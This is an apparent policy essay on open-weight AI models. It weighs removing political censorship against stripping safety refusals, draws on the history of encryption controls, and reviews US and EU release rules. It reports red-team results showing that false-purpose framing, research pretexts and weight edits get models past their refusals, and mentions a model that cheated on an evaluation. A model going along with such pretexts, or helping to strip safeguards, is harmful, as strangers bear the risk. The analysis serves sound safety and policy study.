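By December 2026 the US government was urging everyone to strengthen their encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before any AI model could find them. The companies told the government, which then called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and do not have these flaws.

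The two companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defended continuing the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

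This limit is more promising than the 1990s rules because it keeps a method of attack from spreading and leaves everyone free to protect themselves. It also applies before anyone outside has a copy. The companies have an obvious commercial interest in continuing their research, so their opinion on that point deserves somewhat less weight. But they are not relying on secrecy to last, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

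The arrangement depends on the models being closed. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how customers use their models and cut off anyone trying to break a cipher. Nobody could do that for a private copy of an open-weight model with the same ability, and a careless edit to remove political censorship could also remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

### Where open-weight models resemble encryption

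Green concludes from this history that encryption backdoors "are never worth it". Adrian and colleagues, who include Green, likewise warn against deliberately weakening cryptography. The National Research Council wanted controls that loosened over time, and the White House in 1996 thought a control could be worth having even when foreigners sold similar products. None of them was writing about AI models, so how far their conclusions apply depends on whether the conditions that made the encryption rules fail also hold for AI.

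Once copied, published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. A frontier model is much bigger than PGP and needs far more computing power to run, but users can rent the computers or use a hosting service.

Foreign supply is a bigger problem for the US now than it was in 1996, when American companies led the market and the Council warned that foreign competitors might one day step in if export rules were too strict. Most of the capable open-weight models already come from China. An American rule against exporting weights would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own, and it could leave foreign businesses with fewer alternatives to models trained under Chinese political constraints.

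Good and bad users also sometimes need the same thing. Someone who maintains a program and someone who wants to break into it may both ask a model to find the program's flaws. With encryption this was always the case, because a cipher scrambles whatever anyone gives it, so any cipher that could protect a dissident's message could also protect a terrorist's. A crude abliteration similarly suppresses refusals regardless of what the user wants to ask.

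Political censorship in AI models closely parallels export-grade keys. The US government required weak keys for its own purposes, engineers built them into software that other people reused, and the weakness turned up years later in places the rule was never meant to reach. Chinese law requires developers to restrict what their models say in mainland China, but Ito and Takaguchi found some of those restrictions in a Japanese company's model built from Alibaba's weights. In both cases, the people affected had no reason to expect a foreign or long-abandoned government rule to affect a product they used every day. For them, decensoring a model is more like disabling export-grade keys than removing a safeguard.

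### Where the comparison fails

Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. When the government limited key length, it exposed that person to thieves as well as to the NSA, which is why Green's argument is so strong. A model's refusal to help make a nerve agent doesn't expose its user to anyone, and it takes nothing from a historian who wants an honest account of Tiananmen. If someone removes that refusal from a model with a dangerous capability, the people at risk are strangers who never chose to use the model.

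AI models can also cause harm in a different way from encryption. Encryption can help a terrorist hide a plan, but it doesn't help them come up with it, and police who can't read a message may still have informants, witnesses and the suspect's phone. A model with a dangerous capability could help someone do what they otherwise couldn't, and a single successful attack with a mass-casualty weapon would be a catastrophe. The Council judged that wider use of encryption does more good than harm, but the worst effect of encryption was usually lost evidence. Its judgement doesn't automatically apply to a technology that might supply the means of attack.

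This difference is smaller for some models and some subjects. Restricting a small model that knows little about weapons would create burdens for little gain, much as the export rules did. Hacking falls in between. A model that refuses to look for security flaws can leave defenders less protected, so the encryption experience is more relevant to cybersecurity than to biological weapons.

AI models also differ from ciphers in that they respond to the content of a request. A cipher works the same way whatever the message says, which is partly why governments failed to separate good from bad encryption. Because a model does respond to content, García-Ferrero and colleagues could remove most of a large Qwen model's political refusals without a measured loss of safety refusals, although this worked well on only one of their three models. Because of this difference, the failure to control encryption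 is weak evidence that policy can't distinguish decensoring from removing safeguards.

Training a frontier model also takes more resources than writing encryption software did. Zimmermann was one programmer, and the knowledge he needed was public. Few organisations have enough specialised chips to train a frontier model, and a government can identify those that do. The chips are physical goods, which the Council found easier to control than software.

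But scarce chips don't limit who can alter a frontier model as they limit who can create one, because retraining a model costs far less than training it from scratch, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Creating a frontier model is a little like making encryption hardware in the 1990s, while altering one is more like copying software. Licensing might work reasonably well for the few developers but still fail to control the many people who modify models. Even licensing the developers would require cooperation from China, where several of them are based.

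| Encryption rule | Nearest equivalent for open-weight models | Does the old weakness return? |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for software | Permission to publish weights | Less so before release, because few developers can train a frontier model. Fully after release |
| Short keys for foreigners | A public model trained to be worse at hacking | Partly. The limit can go out of date, but it doesn't leave a hole in other people's security |
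| Key escrow | A module of hazardous knowledge that only vetted laboratories receive | Partly. Someone could steal the module, but most users would never need it |
| Technical capability notice | An order to a company that runs a model | Yes, for anyone able to use a private copy instead |

### Which lessons carry over

The advice never to weaken a technology for the government's benefit applies well to political censorship but poorly to safeguards against weapons. A developer that leaves nerve-agent chemistry out of a general model weakens it in one sense but makes few of its users less safe. Green's warning would apply if a government required a hidden way to control or read from everyone's models. Criminals and foreign agencies would then look for it too, as the FREAK researchers looked for export-grade keys.

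The Council's more cautious lesson applies better to AI models. It thought controls could delay the spread of encryption products but could not contain knowledge of how to make them. Delay reduces harm only if people use the time to make repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their findings while operators replace vulnerable cryptography, and a developer could likewise hold back a model that is unusually good at hacking while maintainers fix the flaws it finds. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so that time may be short.

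Experience with key escrow and export licences also suggests judging a control separately for casual and determined users. If a host removes stripped models from its search results, many people who might have tried one out of curiosity probably won't look elsewhere, an expectation supported by the GCHQ officials' point about criminals who stay with familiar services. A well-funded group will look elsewhere, as the ease with which foreigners got strong encryption suggests. A control should also be judged by its effect on legitimate users. British iCloud customers lost a security feature because of an order aimed at other people, and a host that removed everything labelled "uncensored" would remove decensored models along with the stripped ones.

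Finally, any limit based on what an attacker can afford needs a review date. Only the NSA was supposed to be able to break a 512-bit key, but breaking one eventually cost $104, and software still accepted keys of that length. A regulator might similarly require safeguards in an open-weight model to withstand a certain amount of retraining. That requirement would protect less each year as computing got cheaper and people got better at modifying models, and updating it would not change the copies already published.

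## Do safeguards that can be removed still reduce harm?

Safeguards that people can remove probably still prevent some harm, mainly because some users give up when a model refuses. The evidence is indirect. Testers have measured how often models comply with dangerous requests before and after someone removes their refusals, but there is little public data on how many would-be attackers give up or what the rest manage to do.

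Critics say a removable safeguard is nearly useless once the weights are public, because one person can remove it and share the altered model with everyone. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into mandating guardrails and more into securing computer systems.

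The opposing argument is that most people who misuse a technology use whatever is easiest to get, so even a weak refusal stops some of them. A safeguard may also give defenders more time, and people may reveal what they intend to do by removing it.

### How much friction remains

Suppose 1,000 people a year would ask an open-weight model for help with something dangerous. Of these, 900 are curious or acting on impulse, and 100 are determined. The model's refusals stop 80% of the casual users and 5% of the determined ones, or 725 people. If everyone were equally likely to cause harm, the safeguard would prevent almost three quarters of it. But if a determined user is 50 times as likely to cause harm as a casual one, the safeguard prevents only about 16%.

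These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree that refusals stop most users and still disagree about whether this matters. Removable safeguards are more useful against harassment, which almost anyone can carry out, than against biological weapons, where nearly all the danger comes from a few persistent people.

How much a removable safeguard hinders misuse depends on how easy it is to find an altered copy of the model, not on how hard that copy was to make. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic's researchers spent thousands of dollars to remove the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Other people had put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

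NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. New software lets amateurs abliterate a model, which once took a specialist. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or what for, and it may include many near-copies of the same few originals.

Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 fills 141 files and needs data-centre hardware, so a casual user who downloads it can't run it on a laptop. Smaller stripped models run on home computers but are less capable. Removable safeguards therefore have some value for the most capable models, where misuse matters most, but only until someone offers a stripped version as an online service. Prices are also falling. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2, the previous version,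 at roughly half that of the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Safeguards on published weights seem to give defenders little extra time. If altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days, its refusals delayed misuse by days at most. Keeping a capability in closed models gives defenders much longer, though AISI found that closed models' lead in hacking had shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

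The argument about intent has a similar problem, because downloading a stripped model is, on its own, poor evidence of a dangerous purpose. If a man looks for one after an ordinary model refuses to help him build a bomb, a prosecutor could use that extra step against him. But a historian might download the same abliterated file to discuss Tiananmen, and several people on X said they used such models to make pornography, according to NPR. The questions the man put to the model would be much better evidence, but if he ran it privately, they may exist only on his own computer.

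A refusal that can be removed from a model shares the main weaknesses of key escrow and export-grade encryption keys, since determined people can avoid it and it gets cheaper to defeat each year. Unlike them, it doesn't make its user less safe, so it can be worth having even if it stops only a minority of attackers.

### What GLM-5.2 refused before anyone altered it

Removing a model's refusals can make a difference only if they worked in the original model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, the US government's testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, so they measured the safeguards that come with the weights, not any filters on Z.ai's service.

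CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It was also fairly resistant to publicly known tricks for getting round refusals, and these tricks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the malicious purpose was missing. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and the model never refused. Removing its safeguards would therefore not have reduced refusals on those tasks.

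GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on. This is a fair way to compare what the public can get from each model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. CAISI graded only compliance and detail, so a wrong answer would have counted against a model as much as an equally detailed correct one.

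CAISI says that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, even if they resist clever prompts well. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The model's limited ability was the main constraint on the danger. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit on the full set of V8 tasks, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

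### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 followed in August and was much more capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it at Anthropic for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place.

Vonk reports that the researchers placed GLM-5.3 in a simulated world and tried three approaches, 50 times each. The model refused when they asked it outright to attack a critical system. It complied in 64% of runs when they gave it a false purpose for the work. A method that needs more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers raised this to 92%, and removing the refusals from the weights raised it to 100%.

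With 50 runs, the true rate behind the 64% could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The 100% is more certain, but it applies to one kind of simulated attack. The stripped model still refused 2% to 12% of a broader set of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%. Its answers to science questions did not get worse, so removing the refusals did not noticeably damage the model in this case.

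The comparison with Claude partly reflects differences in access. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's service can't edit its weights, which rules out one of the three approaches, and the service doesn't allow the 92% method either. The false account was the only approach that tested both companies' models on similar terms, and Claude did better in that test.

Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company gains if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the model get only the training, but the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful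 requests. It therefore had some safeguards, and Anthropic's phrase is fairer as a judgement of how easily they fail.

CAISI does not sell models, so its 17 September assessment of GLM-5.3 is a useful check. According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. The two organisations' figures seem to conflict at first.

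| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attacks on known V8 flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, taking control of open-source programs | 4% | 6%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CAISI, attacks on known V8 flaws | 61.1% | 100%, best American score |
| CAISI, a second set of attack tasks | 9.4% | 44.4%, best American score |

Anthropic counted only complete attacks and included every attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier, while CAISI compared it with the best models available in September. Both sets of results are consistent with GLM-5.3 nearly matching a five-month-old model and being four months behind the best ones, though Anthropic's version sounds more alarming.

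GLM-5.3 may be dangerous enough for some purposes even with its safeguards in place. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the official release 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. A criminal who can present an attack as a technical exercise may therefore not need a version with the safeguards removed.

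Scores like these may overstate how well the model would do on private software that wasn't in its training data. In a separate exercise on finding planted flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that the model used code memorized from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.

### A test of requests from would-be terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, ran a pilot covering a wider range of harm. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). The requests covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, and each came in three versions: one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one in which the user claimed to be a researcher.

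The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it, so counting warnings alone would not have revealed those answers. Changing the stated purpose of the same request from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

The sample included two models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Even with the research excuse, the models as a whole complied less than half as often as these two, which suggests that the remaining refusals still prevent some misuse. But the pilot allowed only one question and one answer, while a real user can try again with a better story. Two models are also too few to show how models without safety training usually behave.

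Models refused about 80% of requests for help with explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests for help with planning and avoiding detection. A group that already has weapons might find the second kind of help more useful, and could get much of it without altering a model.

Developers can evidently train open-weight models to refuse well. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind.

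### From a willing answer to an actual attack

A model that complies with every request may still give little uplift, because its answers might be wrong or available in a library. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, since a chemist may already know what would impress a novice.

Policymakers also need to consider marginal risk, which is the extra risk that a particular release or alteration adds to what already exists. Removing a model's safeguards adds very little risk if ten equally capable models without safeguards are already in circulation, but it may add a lot if the model can do something no public model could do before. The added risk depends on how many people get the model, how much it improves their chances of causing harm and how much damage they could do, none of which a compliance rate measures directly.

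The usual objection to warnings about models with their safeguards removed is that these models offer little more than a search engine. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. On hacking, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) similarly notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models.

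Tech Against Terrorism tested the objection by running automated web searches for the same requests, gathering what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and grading the models' answers against that. About a third of responses gave real help beyond the search results. On explosives and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information.

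This is a good reason to reject the strongest form of the search-engine objection. But the pilot collected about 90 responses per model, so "at least one" is an easy standard to meet. It also graded only what the models wrote, not whether a novice could carry out the instructions. Someone with an excellent answer could still fail for lack of equipment, materials or practice.

Comparing a model with a search engine can also miss help that has little to do with finding facts. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. With them, a gang that already knows how to break into a company could break into more companies. Unlike a search engine, a model can also praise a user's plan to build a bomb. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism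 researcher, told NPR that he worries more about models stripped of safeguards encouraging lonely users than about the information they give.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These figures show that attackers use AI, but not that the attacks would have failed without it, and they don't separate out models whose safeguards had been removed. Popular chatbots with their safeguards in place have also helped people plan mass violence, according to NPR. The evidence about models with safeguards removed is mostly anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, but this could have been a boast.

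In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, pointed out that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But the weights had been public only since late August, and developers receive no records from private copies. Suppose criminals had used the model in three serious attacks by then, and investigators had a 10% chance of publicly tracing each one to it. There would be a 73% chance that they had traced none. If the chance of tracing each attack were 50%, the chance of tracing none would fall to about 13%, so the absence of traced attacks would be much more reassuring.

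The record will become more informative over time if investigators look for signs of AI use and publish what they find. Otherwise, Lambert's observation won't show whether criminals are using a model unnoticed or not using it at all.

### People who need a model that does not refuse

Refusals also hinder useful work. Someone who maintains a browser may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a fix works. If the model refuses, the flaw may stay unfixed longer.

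Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Axios reports that OpenAI has made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. Programmes like these let a developer relax refusals for people it has checked, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may never be invited.

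That volunteer can obtain open weights. According to a news report carried by traeai, GLM-5.3 could give companies a cheaper way to scan for hidden bugs, and Z.ai launched a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside it.

Defenders don't necessarily need stripped models. In CAISI's and Irregular's tests, the intact GLM models refused none of the technical attack tasks. Stripping mainly makes a model comply with openly malicious requests, which somebody repairing a browser has little reason to make. Refusing those requests therefore hardly hinders defenders in this kind of work, but it also stops few attackers, because they can ask without stating their intent.

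Some people do need answers to openly malicious requests. Hunter told NPR that police may want to simulate a terrorist attack, and an AI security executive said that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors. Far fewer people need such answers than want honest political answers.

### What would show whether friction deters

Hosts have some of the most useful data. They could publish how often people download stripped models compared with the originals, and what happens after they hide or remove a popular one. If downloads fell and stayed down across several hosts, the added difficulty would be deterring people. It would not be deterring them if the same file reappeared elsewhere within a week and was just as popular. Researchers can't tell an attacker from a historian by download counts, though, so they would also need evidence of what people wanted the models for.

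Companies that run closed models could report how many users stop asking, reword the request or close their accounts after a refusal on a dangerous subject. The companies can't track users who leave for a model without safeguards, but if a large share of users stopped asking, that would support the friction argument.

Police and court files could provide some of the missing evidence. For each plot involving AI, investigators could record which model the suspect used, whether anyone had altered it, whether another model had refused first, and what the model's answers contributed to the plot. Tech Against Terrorism's 30 or so cases would be enough to start. These cases would over-represent people who got caught, who may also be the people most easily deterred by a refusal.

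The most direct evidence would come from a trial with volunteers who have no relevant expertise. Researchers could give them a harmless task that requires similar planning and problem-solving to a dangerous one, and randomly assign them to use a search engine, a model with safeguards, or a model whose safeguards have been removed. They would have to train the model with safeguards to refuse the harmless task as if it were dangerous. They could then compare the results of the group whose model had no safeguards with those of the search engine group, to measure how much the model helps, and with those of the other model group, to measure the effect of the refusals. A fourth group could start with the safeguarded model but be allowed to look for one without safeguards, to measure how many people would do so.

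Such a trial would need to be large. If 10% of people succeeded with one model and 20% with another, researchers would need about 200 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, they would probably miss it, and someone could cite the result as proof that safeguards don't matter. Paid volunteers would also have less reason to persist than someone planning an attack, so even a large trial would be a better guide to casual misuse than to determined misuse.

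## Can rules on releasing models tell the two kinds of change apart?

Most current and proposed rules on releasing models don't distinguish removing political censorship from removing safeguards against dangerous use. They apply mainly to companies that use enormous computing power or earn a lot of money, and someone who alters a published model usually does neither. A more promising rule would require each capable model to be tested, before its weights are released, as if its refusals had already been removed. If a model passed, it would matter much less which refusals people removed later.

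### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and can generate language, images or video. A model with about a billion parameters typically reaches that level, so the Act covers small models as well as frontier ones.

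Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a genuinely free licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

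Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. Refusal training therefore can't get a highly capable model out of the stricter category. This rule suits open-weight models well, because other people can remove the refusals within days.

The guidelines are much less useful once someone alters a model. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the alteration causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted by PYMNTS). As a guide, it looks at whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that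 modifiers who don't know the original figure can use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on these models but mentions no change to the one-third figure, so it is probably still current.

Small edits use far less than a third of the computing power of the original training. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on hazardous biology, they used about 0.06% as much text as in the original training. Computing power rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so the retraining was about 600 times below the threshold. Abliteration can take even less. A historian who removes a model's censorship and a criminal who removes its safeguards would both fall far below the threshold.

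The wording behind the compute threshold does separate the two kinds of change, however. Teaching a model to give an honest account of Tiananmen doesn't change its systemic risk, while stripping the safeguards from a model with a dangerous capability arguably increases it, however little computing power that takes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, so the Commission could try to treat someone who publishes a stripped model as its provider. It seems unlikely to do so soon, since it describes the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a regulatory burden. It would also have to find the person, because under the guidelines the provider is whoever develops and uploads the model, not the site that hosts it.

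A newer EU rule distinguishes more clearly between kinds of safeguard. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to stop it producing child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The rule covers only this material, so removing safeguards against it could break the rule, but removing political refusals could not. The ban applies to AI systems, and it is less clear whether it covers model weights released on their own.

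### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing the worst risks from its models.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It also defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use revenue only to define that category, so a developer with little revenue can still be covered.

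SB 53 is less clear about whether it covers someone who modifies another developer's model. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the computing power used to train the original model counts toward the altered model's total, a hobbyist who makes a tiny edit to a very large model has arguably trained a frontier model. If only the hobbyist's own computing power counts, the law doesn't apply to the edit. Under either reading, SB 53 treats decensoring and safeguard stripping alike.

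These laws could still be useful before release. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could state in its framework whether it tested the model with the refusals removed and what it found. Anyone deciding whether to host or alter the model would then know how much its safety depended on those refusals.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring developers to build in a way to shut their models down completely. This requirement set off a debate about open-source development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer, so a strict version of the requirement would have stopped anyone from publishing the weights of a covered model. Without the weights, nobody could have removed either the model's safeguards or its political censorship. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

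### Federal reviews and three bills in Congress

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. PPC Land (2026) reports that this revived a safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the new reviews were voluntary, so a developer could decline. They also covered only the developer's own release, not changes other people later make to the weights.

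Federal policy has become stricter since then. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the administration's current approach as approval before release in all but name. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Congress is considering three bills that would put federal oversight into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

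| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for releasing a model | No binding federal safety standard | Approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Who tests | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

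The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model only through its own service would have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks before or when it published the weights. This is a sensible trigger, because filters, account checks and monitoring stop protecting anyone once the weights are published. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the wording may have changed.

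FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk also separates political refusals from safeguards much better than a computing threshold does. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of a few things, such as giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An honest answer about Falun Gong doesn't meet that definition.

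The difficulty is in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under the July text, a company must reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. An assessor who counted the full effect of refusal training could approve an open-weight model whose main protection would be gone within a week. For published weights, an assessor should count only the protections that would survive an attempt to remove them.

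The July bill also reserves its heaviest duties for the richest companies. A developer needs continuing assessment by an outside organisation only if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that gives its weights away may never earn that much, however capable its models are. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a smaller frontier developer's model in an emergency, initially for up to 45 days, but an order issued after the weights were published wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

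MONITOR and SAFE AI would both control the release of models, so publishing weights would presumably need the same clearance as offering a model through a service. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill introduced in September 2025 would explicitly prohibit deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless the developer was taking part in a federal evaluation programme.

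SAFE AI is meant to leave room for stronger state rules. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures, including testing, would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would be available almost at once. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI estimated, they will have passed today's best closed models in hacking long before the testing starts.

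### Controlling weights as exports

The US has also tried to treat weights as a controlled export. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. The rule did not apply to published weights, much as the encryption rules of 2000 had exempted published source code from review. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

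The exemption was realistic, because a licence can do little to control a file that anyone can download. It also meant that the rule did not restrict decensoring or safeguard stripping. A modifier could have posted an altered copy of Llama publicly without permission, even though Anthropic or OpenAI would have needed it to send their own weights to a data centre abroad.

In June 2026 the government used export restrictions to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. This followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's refusals. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* complains that the administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. It adds that the administration treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although that model had similar capabilities, and asks whether the administration was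 punishing Anthropic after their falling-out over military uses.

The restriction had an effect because Anthropic controlled access to the model and could suspend it, which nobody can do once a model's weights are published. A successful jailbreak, the reason for the order, would also be a poor standard for blocking open-weight models, since anyone can alter such a model to get past its refusals. Under that standard, no capable open-weight model would qualify for release, even one without dangerous knowledge.

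Other proposals singled out Chinese models. PPC Land summarises a July 2026 Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these efforts.

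A rule based on a model's country of origin could easily get the distinction backwards. A broad ban on Chinese models might cover R1 1776, Perplexity's decensored version of DeepSeek-R1, but it wouldn't affect an American model that somebody had stripped of its safeguards.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also hold back weights when no law requires it. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights, while it finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. In Z.ai's own tests, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

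In the meantime, Z.ai gave a small group of partners access and planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for users it had verified. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

The delay can't have achieved much by strengthening the model's refusals, since altered versions appeared within days of the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model. The two weeks were more useful for fixing security flaws. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that included the Linux kernel. If maintainers fixed a flaw before the release, copies stripped of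 their refusals couldn't exploit it on updated computers.

Two weeks is very little time for that many repairs, particularly when volunteers maintain some of the software. A regulator could set a longer delay for models that are unusually good at hacking. This would treat everyone who later modifies the model the same, and anyone would still be free to decensor it after release. A delay would do much less about biological weapons, because nobody can update the human immune system the way developers update software.

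### The July dispute over open weights

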